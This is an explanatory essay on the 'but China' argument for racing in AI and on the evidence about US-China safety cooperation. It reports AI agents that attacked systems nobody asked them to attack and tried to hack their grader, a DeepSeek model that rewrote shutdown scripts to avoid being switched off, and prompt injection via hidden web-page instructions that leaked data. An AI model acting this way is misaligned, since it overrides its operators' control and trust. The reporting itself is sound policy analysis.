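# The "But China" Argument for Racing in AI, and the Evidence on US-China Safety Cooperation

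## What is the "but China" argument, and where did it come from?

The "but China" argument is the claim that the United States should not slow or restrict its AI development because of its rivalry with China. Its proponents reason that if the United States held back, China would take the lead, which would do more harm than the restriction could prevent. American politicians and company leaders have used the argument to oppose a pause in AI development and safety laws, and Facebook once prepared to use it to oppose its own break-up.

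Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, gave a short version of the argument in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had just called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had publicly agreed. Johnson told reporters that there could be no moratorium, "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). He said companies could regulate themselves, but he also wanted independent auditors and transparency from developers, so he did not take the argument to rule out every safeguard.

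The dispute is mostly about frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Training and running these models takes computing power, or "compute", which comes mainly from specialised chips. American companies design the leading chips, so the US government can withhold them. Its export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

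Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, puts heavy weight on loss of control as a danger that might justify slowing down. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Amodei cites a recent incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, misbehaving in the same way, could take over the entire internet.

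In diplomacy, official talks between governments are called Track I. Track II dialogues bring together experts from two countries who have no authority to bind their governments. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, describes a form in between, Track 1.5, which officials attend in a private capacity.

### The five premises

People who use the argument rarely spell it out. In full, it needs five premises:

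1. The country with the most capable AI will hold decisive national power.
2. China seeks that position, and would not slow down if the United States did.
3. The American lead is small enough for safety measures to forfeit it.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk of an accident, loss of control included, that comes with going fast.
5. The two countries cannot reach or enforce an agreement to slow down together.

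Premise 1 sets the stakes. Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, stated it in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025), writing that AI would probably become "the most powerful and strategic technology in history". The usual reasoning is that AI systems help to build better AI systems, so whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model turns into military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. The question is fair, because a lead in AI is not the same as a lead in national power, and the argument is incomplete without an explanation of how one produces the other.

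Premise 2 is a claim about Chinese aims. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* quotes a Microsoft executive who, in the 2023 debate, did not believe "for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because Americans had chosen to. Some Chinese statements fit this view. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount". But a refusal to slow down does not show what China is trying to achieve. The premise depends on whether China is in the same race as the United States and whether it takes the dangers seriously.

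Premise 3 depends on how long the American lead is and whether a given safety measure would take long enough to use it up. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models several months or more behind. If the lead were nine months, the argument would count heavily against a two-year halt but hardly at all against three weeks of testing before release.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has put premise 4 most bluntly. In an essay against safety regulation, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Amodei supports the premise in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* by arguing that the Chinese government has committed human rights violations and behaved aggressively abroad, and would be far less restrained if it could match the United States in AI.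 Even if he is right, that danger has to be weighed against the risks of racing. Haste could make an AI more likely to escape human control, and such an AI might not spare the country that built it. The case for racing therefore also depends on whether premises 1 and 4, if true, would justify it as a strategy.

Premise 5 rules out a joint slowdown. Without it, the other four premises together show at most that the United States should not slow down alone, because two rivals who both fear an accident could still slow down together. Thorbecke reports that most people assume cooperation with Beijing on frontier risks is impossible, but disagrees with them. The evidence on who is right includes what safety researchers who work with Chinese colleagues think, how much the two countries' researchers already work together, and which safety work rivals can share without helping each other race. It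 also includes what the governments have agreed and whether each side could check that the other keeps a limit.

### One argument, several conclusions

People draw at least four conclusions from these premises: that the United States should not regulate AI at home, that it should not pause on its own, that it should tighten its controls on chips, and that the government should give the industry more support, in money, energy or contracts. Many people accept some of these conclusions and reject others.

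The clearest case is Amodei, who holds premises 1 and 4 firmly and thinks premises 3 and 5 are too pessimistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He then proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in the companies, along with speed limits on AI that improves itself. He supports coordination with China on safety and wants to keep the export controls. In his September essay, he says the United States would not lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown.

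People who agree that there is a race disagree about chip controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the controls "misguided". David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", argued that it was better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. He defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. A May 2026 opinion piece in The Daily Wire takes a middle position. It supports stopping chip smuggling but argues that the controls are not a full strategy, since they cannot make the rest of the world depend on American products.

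The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the most careful treatment of the argument as it applies to domestic regulation, in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026). The argument is that regulation stifles innovation, so if only the United States regulates, it falls behind and the same harms arrive anyway, from China. Sunstein replies that the answer depends on what a given rule is for. Nobody says Americans must wait to sue a polluting power plant until China allows such suits, because the harm is domestic and the remedy works whatever China does. AI companies are already subject to laws on fraud, libel and trespass on the same basis. Whether a regulator should extend this kind of protection, to cybersecurity for instance, mostly doesn't depend on China. Sunstein concedes that a rule could backfire, for example by delaying AI that defends against cyberattacks.

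Matt Reardon, a reader, replied beneath the essay that this misses the regulation people are really fighting about. Hardly anyone disputes that some AI rules are sensible, he wrote, but people disagree about rules strong enough to make us feel safe from existential risks, which would directly affect the capabilities that may decide a winner-take-all contest. This is a good reply. Sunstein's examples refute the blanket claim that no regulation makes sense without China, but they don't refute the narrower claim about measures that slow frontier AI development itself.

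The argument may also be wrong about how American regulation would affect China. According to an analysis described in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), Chinese progress depends closely on the pace of American progress, so American rules could slow both.

### History

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Within a year, the argument had come up at a Senate hearing.

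On 10 April 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had obtained the data of up to 87 million users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which changes in the law would help and which would not. Zuckerberg named two principles that Congress might write into law, plain explanations of data use and user control over content, and then turned to innovation and face recognition (CNN, *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress*, 2018). He said companies should get special consent for such features, but Americans had to be able to innovate in them, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" (VentureBeat, *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems*). Later in the hearing, he called Chinese internet companies a "real strategic and competitive threat" (Quartz, *Zuckerberg's talking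 points*).

Transformer treats this testimony as an attempt to head off oversight. Zuckerberg's notes fit that description better than his spoken answer, in which he also offered a consent rule. A photographer captured the notes during a break, and Competition Policy International's *Facebook’s China Argument Revealed in Zuckerberg’s Hearing Notes* reproduces the entry on a possible break-up of the company: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies".

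The theme came up again at a House antitrust hearing in July 2020, where Zuckerberg (2020) warned in written testimony that China was building "its own version of the internet". The heads of Amazon, Apple and Google also pointed to China, according to CNAS's *To Counter China Online, Regulate Big Tech* (2020), a commentary whose title reverses the argument. These warnings were about market position and whose values would shape the internet, not about dangerous AI.

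The argument became more forceful when it was applied to defence. In 2019 Mark Esper, the US defence secretary, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into war-fighting fastest "wins". In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls in October 2022. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's budget request for AI grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

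OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the controls, and the argument changed. Policy circles in Washington took up the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first lasting dominance. This is the strongest form of premise 1, whereas Zuckerberg had argued only that Facebook might lose ground to competitors. When critics proposed a moratorium on some AI research in 2023, the reply was already familiar enough for Nonzero, Robert Wright's newsletter, to label it the "Because China" argument. Wright answered that the same fear is a reason for caution, because America would lose if AI threw its society into chaos while China stayed stable.

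The best-known statement of the finish-line version is the 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected China's leaders to recognise how much AGI mattered, and thought the "very survival" of the free world depended on the outcome. Aschenbrenner proposed a trillion-dollar build-out of computing infrastructure and power. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer puts the fund at over $1.5 billion.

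In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to American ones in some respects at lower cost. Many people concluded that chip controls had failed. Amodei's post on DeepSeek answered them, and it remains the most explicit derivation of the case for controls:

- Models improve steadily as developers train them with more compute. Efficiency also improves, by his guess about fourfold a year, which makes any fixed level of ability cheaper.
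- Companies do not respond by buying fewer chips. They spend the savings on smarter models. DeepSeek's low costs lay roughly on the expected curve, with a base model close to American ones seven to ten months older.
- AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would still take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027.
- If China could get millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar". Even from parity, China might then pull ahead, because it could direct more talent and capital to military uses and has a large industrial base.
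- If China could not, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one.
- Only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China.

Amodei hedged the most important step in his argument, writing that it was unclear whether a unipolar world would last. He used the Chinese model R1 as evidence for tighter chip controls, but his post did not argue against domestic safety rules. Sacks used R1 to argue for looser domestic rules. He said it showed that President Trump had been right to rescind Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which "hamstrung American AI companies".

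The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan made the race official policy. It opens with the line "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI", and it calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws and speeding up government purchases. At a House hearing in June 2025, an opening statement described AI as "the defining strategic asset of the 21st century" and called for airtight export controls (US Congress, 2025). Anthropic made a similar case for protecting the American lead in compute in a May 2026 policy paper, which sketched two scenarios for 2028.

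In the autumn of 2026, the day after Amodei's call to slow down, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). He allowed for guardrails but didn't specify any. Johnson said on CNN the same day that "China will overlap us" if the government stepped in (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Later that month, Trump told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

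The argument had changed less than its opponents, who now included company leaders asking for a slowdown while still wanting an American lead. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as wanting both that lead and cooperation with China. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who think both sides of the American debate want to contain China. If Chinese officials think so too, repeated American talk of keeping the lead gradually makes premise 5 truer.

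### The lobbying charge

Transformer's article accuses the industry of promoting the race story because it is profitable. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group with funding from Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China while its chief executive attacked state AI laws. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to justify every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. A political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

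According to The New Yorker, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Thorbecke adds that since ChatGPT's release, American companies seem to have faced the most pressure from each other, despite what they say about China.

This is good evidence that companies used the argument to get things they wanted anyway. The copyright request is the strongest example, because it has so little to do with national survival. It is weaker evidence about whether the companies believed the argument, and Transformer concedes that some advocates sincerely do. The companies also did not invent the fear. Transformer's history of the argument begins with a Chinese government plan, and it traces the 2022 chip controls partly to officials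 such as Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford.

The charge of self-interest can also be made against more than one side, and dismissing every speaker with a stake in the outcome would leave hardly anyone. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. The Daily Wire's piece accuses Anthropic of using export controls to justify rules that would entrench its own position. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic and paid for some of the think-tank work behind the Biden administration's approach.

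The argument can be self-interested and still be true, because whether China would slow down does not depend on who profits from saying it wouldn't. Self-interest seems to explain people's conclusions better than their premises. Nvidia wants to export chips, developers have wanted fewer rules, and defence contractors want contracts, yet all of them cite China. Motive should count, though, when a factual claim rests on the speaker's word. Wang told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He may have been right, but he was selling AI to the Pentagon at the time, so the figure needs a second source.

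## Is China running the same race, and does it take the dangers seriously?

Premise 2 is that China seeks the most capable AI and would not slow down if the United States did. People who say this usually speak of China as one actor, but the government and the companies want somewhat different things, and what they want now doesn't settle what they would do after an American slowdown. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes people in the AI industry who told him they were not experts on China and then defended American strategy with claims about China. The dozen experts he interviewed disagreed with each other.

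### What the government wants

China's main AI policy, "AI+", is mostly about putting AI to use. The State Council, China's cabinet, published the plan in August 2025. It covers six areas, from scientific research to public administration, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) highlights its target of spreading AI applications across 90 percent of large parts of the economy within five years. Brian Tse heads Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, tests models and advises Chinese companies and regulators. He said in *Chinese AI*, an autumn 2025 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that AI is now by far the technology Chinese leaders care about most, but they see it as an aid to many industries. Americans, by contrast, tend to ask whether each new result means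 AGI is close.

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, trace a cycle in Beijing's regulation of AI, in which leaders let companies grow when they feel China is weak and reassert control when they feel it is strong. From 2017 to early 2020, the government put large sums into AI and regulated it little. Then many in the Communist Party concluded that China had largely caught up. Regulators blocked the share sale of the payments company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote rules for recommendation algorithms. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence, in a year when economic growth fell to 3.1 percent.

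The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), took a few months to adjust. In April 2023 it drafted a rule requiring developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars and companies objected, and the CAC published a softer version in July. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored the leaders' confidence while the economy stayed weak, so the two forces behind the cycle now work against each other.

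This history gives some reason to doubt premise 2. If the cycle continues, an American sprint would give Beijing a reason to loosen its rules, while a narrower gap would make it easier to tighten them. But two swings are a small sample. In the strict years the government targeted political content and the power of large companies, and it has never held back a model for being too capable.

AGI is absent from the plan, but Beijing's treatment of DeepSeek and leading AI researchers suggests that it considers frontier AI important. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that provincial officials screen DeepSeek's potential investors and that some of its staff have handed in their passports. China has also told leading AI researchers to avoid travel to the United States. The state owned part of DeepSeek by July 2026, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026),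 a set of reports from the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

### What the companies want

Several Chinese developers say they are trying to build AGI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, told Thompson that DeepSeek names AGI as its goal and that Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, names AGI and global expansion. Other companies have talked on earnings calls about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. A leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed to the same aim. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference in September 2025 that AGI was a starting point and superintelligence the eventual goal.

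Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for taking these statements so seriously. A year earlier, Tse described companies that cared more about self-sufficiency, useful products and profit, and that rarely discussed when AGI would arrive. Graylin, who spoke with Chinese developers in Shanghai, heard them define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and describe it as one long-term goal among several. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by the economically valuable work it can do, so a company that reached the Chinese goal would have something very close to the American one.

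China and the US may differ more in how they pursue AGI than in whether they pursue it. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion in software. She points out that each side's forecast favours what it already has, and China is strong in robotics but short of chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also attributes Chinese developers' direction to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy. If the chip shortage explains part of China's approach, more chips could change it.

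### What the chip orders show

Purchases are better evidence of urgency than policy documents, because a country that believes it is in a race has to spend money to compete. In 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip weak enough to pass the export controls, and China refused to buy it. The host of Cognitive Revolution asked why a country in an all-out race to AGI would turn down any chip it could get.

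China may have refused Nvidia's H20 chips because it was in no hurry. Beijing may also have wanted its companies to rely on Huawei and other domestic suppliers, since Washington could cut off Nvidia's sales again at any time. Both explanations could be true, because a domestic chip industry takes years to build, and a government that expected the contest to be over by 2027 would presumably have bought the H20s as well. The refusal is therefore evidence against the idea that the Chinese state is rushing to win within a few years, but it is consistent with a state preparing to win a long rivalry.

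It is much weaker evidence about the companies. Developers told Graylin in July 2026 that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and that frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies access through partners abroad. A company that can rent Blackwells in Southeast Asia, as Moonshot allegedly has, loses little by doing without H20s, so its orders for permitted chips inside China would understate its demand for chips. Spending on offshore computing would be a better measure, but companies have good reason not to disclose it.

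### Testing rules and national standards

A country can pursue advanced AI and still take precautions. China requires companies to test consumer-facing AI products before release. In 2025, the host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast judged this requirement stricter than any in America, but about as strict as what the leading American companies did voluntarily. Companies in China also have to register their services, and they filed 238 generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China in 2024, up from 64 the year before.

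Much of this testing has little to do with catastrophe. Singer and Sheehan describe special CAC teams that audit whether models give acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. The rules are also limited to services offered to the public. They don't cover models that a company runs only inside its own laboratory or models that the armed forces use, although a loss of control could begin with either.

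Loss of control does appear in China's national guidance. In September 2026, TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* under the CAC's direction. One of the framework's five principles is to ensure trustworthy use and prevent loss of control. The preface describes AI that has begun to speed up its own improvement, and warns that people may become unable to foresee or control the technology's pace and direction. A page later, the committee names innovation and development as the first priority.

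Chinese officials do act on more immediate dangers. In March 2026 China's cybersecurity emergency team warned of weaknesses in OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. For example, hidden instructions in web pages could trick it into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the topic passed a million views on the social network RedNote (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*). TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has since proposed eight standards for AI agents. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the committee's report is mainly about data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, with a few measures to limit an agent's autonomy. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes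 a state-led benchmark that covers similar everyday problems, including data leaks and invented answers.

The more extreme risks of AI have moved up China's agenda, from a low base. Tse dates the change to 2024, when a major party meeting called for a system to oversee AI safety. In February 2025 the government added AI to its national emergency plan, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. Two months later Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks. Tse says such statements matter more than those from an equivalent White House meeting would, because local officials, companies and investors study them to learn where to put resources. Even so, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape control but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority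 because it was unlikely to arise soon. By September 2026 the AI regulator was also warning about loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks, according to the newsletter's archive.

### CnAISDA and the people who test models

In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) beside the AI summit in Paris. They presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test frontier models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) instead describes CnAISDA as a network of existing organisations, centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing, that represents China in international talks and advises the government. It doesn't test models itself, and it has no rules to impose on developers.

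CnAISDA's influence comes from its members, who include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Several of the experts involved have warned publicly about catastrophic risks. But one member, a research centre under the industry ministry, has little record in AI policy and does some testing and product development for the military industry. Singer and colleagues believe the leaders' claim to have government support, but cannot say exactly how the association relates to the government. They suspect that Beijing backs it largely to gain a place in global discussions. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the July 2025 Shanghai conference records that CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on AI safety there.

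Some member institutions do test models. Paul Triolo, who also reported from Shanghai in 2026, considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in the country. It runs OpenCompass, a large public platform of model tests, and its staff know how frontier models work because they train their own. But this also makes the laboratory a competitor of the companies it would judge, which weakens it as an evaluator. Triolo found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings affect regulatory approval. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, also runs safety assessments, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how it invites companies to register. Judging by the public record, a Chinese company can refuse to let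 outsiders test its new model for dangerous abilities.

### What the companies disclose

Around the time of R1's release, sixteen Chinese companies made safety commitments much like those that developers from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But Chinese companies still publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results available by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The count includes models from years when few companies anywhere published such results, but nine out of 857 is very few even allowing for that. Developers may also have run tests privately.

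DeepSeek has lately done better. It paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside test of its model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and some of them are unflattering:

- Without added guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases. With guardrails, it did so in 12 percent.
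- Attackers who adapted their methods to the model's refusals lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails won back between 18 and 47 points.
- The model showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. Its dangerous abilities were below those of the best models, open or closed, in all five areas tested.

The shutdown figure may not reflect how the model behaves outside tests, because it often recognised that this kind of test was a test. The larger problem is that DeepSeek releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the guardrails. Still, commissioning a test that it cannot suppress is better evidence of a company's concern than signing a list of commitments.

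DeepSeek paid Concordia AI a fee fixed in advance for this assessment, and Concordia also advises Chinese companies and regulators, so it is not wholly disinterested. Still, its results do not read like promotion. In May 2026 it reported that Chinese and other frontier models were getting better safeguards against misuse while their loss-of-control safety stagnated. Its newsletter also lists recent steps by companies: a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, and limits on the help that Moonshot's Kimi gives with cyberattacks.

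Chinese research on AI safety has grown as well. The latest edition of Concordia AI's annual report, "State of AI Safety in China", published in July 2026, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, so the growth is better evidence of academic interest than of companies' priorities.

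### What "safety" means in China

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials have long used it for public order and social stability, so a Chinese regulator who promises safe AI may be promising censorship. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI, and that parts of the official idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

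Two visitors to the 2026 Shanghai conference came home with different impressions. Graylin reported that regulators still meant control of information by "safety", and that developers treated safety as compliance and already found the rules a burden. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several argued that if Washington cared about safety it would let them have more chips, because companies short of computing power cut corners on testing. That argument serves their interests, but the shortage does create that incentive. Triolo saw a major change since the previous year. He pointed to Xi's opening speech, which a leading safety researcher joked he could have written himself, and to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's work on testing models throughout their development.

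Triolo and Graylin can both be right, because they were describing different people. Triolo's evidence comes mainly from laboratories and institutes that specialise in evaluation and governance, and Graylin's from commercial developers and people close to the regulators. The developers matter most for the risk of losing control of AI, because they decide what to train and when to release it.

Ordinary Chinese people put little pressure on them. In a KPMG survey, 69 percent of respondents in China said that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, against 35 percent in the United States. Tse cites another survey in which Chinese respondents accepted that AGI might threaten human existence but still wanted it developed because they thought the risk could be controlled. He attributes this optimism to the economic growth people have lived through, with income per head rising more than 140-fold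 within his parents' lifetimes. However, Sheehan finds in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of unemployment has risen sharply over the past two years, among the public and apparently among senior officials too. That fear could lead to rules on layoffs without making anyone more careful about superintelligence.

### How to read Chinese experts

American advocates of cooperation often quote Chinese scientists who warn about AI, but these statements are hard to interpret. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that prominent figures rarely contradict Party guidelines, and sometimes repeat a message because they were told to, whether or not they believe it. Experts have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled its view. Some may talk about AI risk partly to join an international class of farsighted scientists.

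The essay also argues that the warnings are probably not a show put on for foreigners. Most of them come from speeches and articles in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, which nobody promoted abroad. If they were meant to deceive foreigners, they have mainly alarmed Chinese people instead. This argument seems right, and it removes the crudest reason for ignoring the warnings, but it doesn't show that the speakers will act on them.

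How Chinese AI leaders use the money and staff they control is a better test of their concern about the dangers than what they say. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause. He later said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, and has called for as much investment in managing risks as in development, but his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing for dangerous abilities, so his warnings deserve more weight than Huang's. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University has warned about uncontrollable neural networks for years, but he is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security.

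The same test applies to companies and the state. Postponing a release or setting aside computing power for safety research would show that a developer was willing to make sacrifices for safety. A law giving outside testers access to models before release would show that the Chinese government was willing to require such sacrifices.

### If America slowed down

The United States has not slowed down, so nobody has yet seen what China would do if it did. The closest available evidence is China's response to American proposals. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) notes that Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies all said in June and July 2026 that safety might require slower development. Some Chinese media covered these statements, but officials did not respond until September, after Amodei combined the idea with tighter chip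 controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Even then, most of the anger in state media was about what Amodei had said about China, and very little was about the pace of AI.

The foreign ministry expressed contempt, but Zhuang finds that the wider technology and policy community was sceptical. Many people doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan unworkable, and some influential policy experts said privately that a slower pace interested them. Private remarks by unnamed people are weak evidence, and Gao Wen's public insistence on development points the other way. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the two governments did not agree to slow anything at their September summit. But refusing to be slowed by a rival that plans to keep its lead does not mean refusing to slow down under any terms.

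In a blog post, DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu makes the "but China" argument with the countries swapped. Liu writes the low-level code that runs models efficiently on chips, and he expects AI to match him at it within a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates his reasons for carrying on. If he slacked off or sabotaged the training, he wrote, other companies' models would still develop and end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He added that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His post supports the prediction that Chinese companies would not stop by themselves. But Liu carries on because he expects everyone else to, and a slowdown that included everyone would remove that reason.

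Chinese companies might also slow down without deciding to. Chorzempa says they see themselves as fast followers, who let American companies do the hard work on alignment and security and expect to benefit from it later. That is worrying if the Americans are rushing, because the followers would inherit any gaps in American safety work. It also fits the analysis that ties Chinese progress to the American pace, because followers can move quickly only while someone ahead is showing them what works. After an American slowdown, Chinese developers could keep catching up for a time, but once they reached the frontier they would have to do the expensive research themselves, with fewer chips.

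## How large is the American lead, and would safety measures use it up?

Premise 3 is that the American lead is so small that safety measures would use it up. Most estimates from 2026 put China's best models four to nine months behind America's. Testing and disclosure rules like those of California and New York would probably reduce that lead by days or weeks, while a long pause by the United States alone could eliminate it.

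### The gap in months

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This measures China's position only indirectly, because the open-weight group includes models from other countries and leaves out closed Chinese models.

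American companies have since advanced the frontier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI puts the frontier's recent trend at 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. The gap jumps when an American company releases a model and shrinks when a Chinese company releases one in response, so a measurement from any single week is unreliable.

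The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model that the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had released in June. The model's general abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking abilities to those of an Anthropic model four months older.

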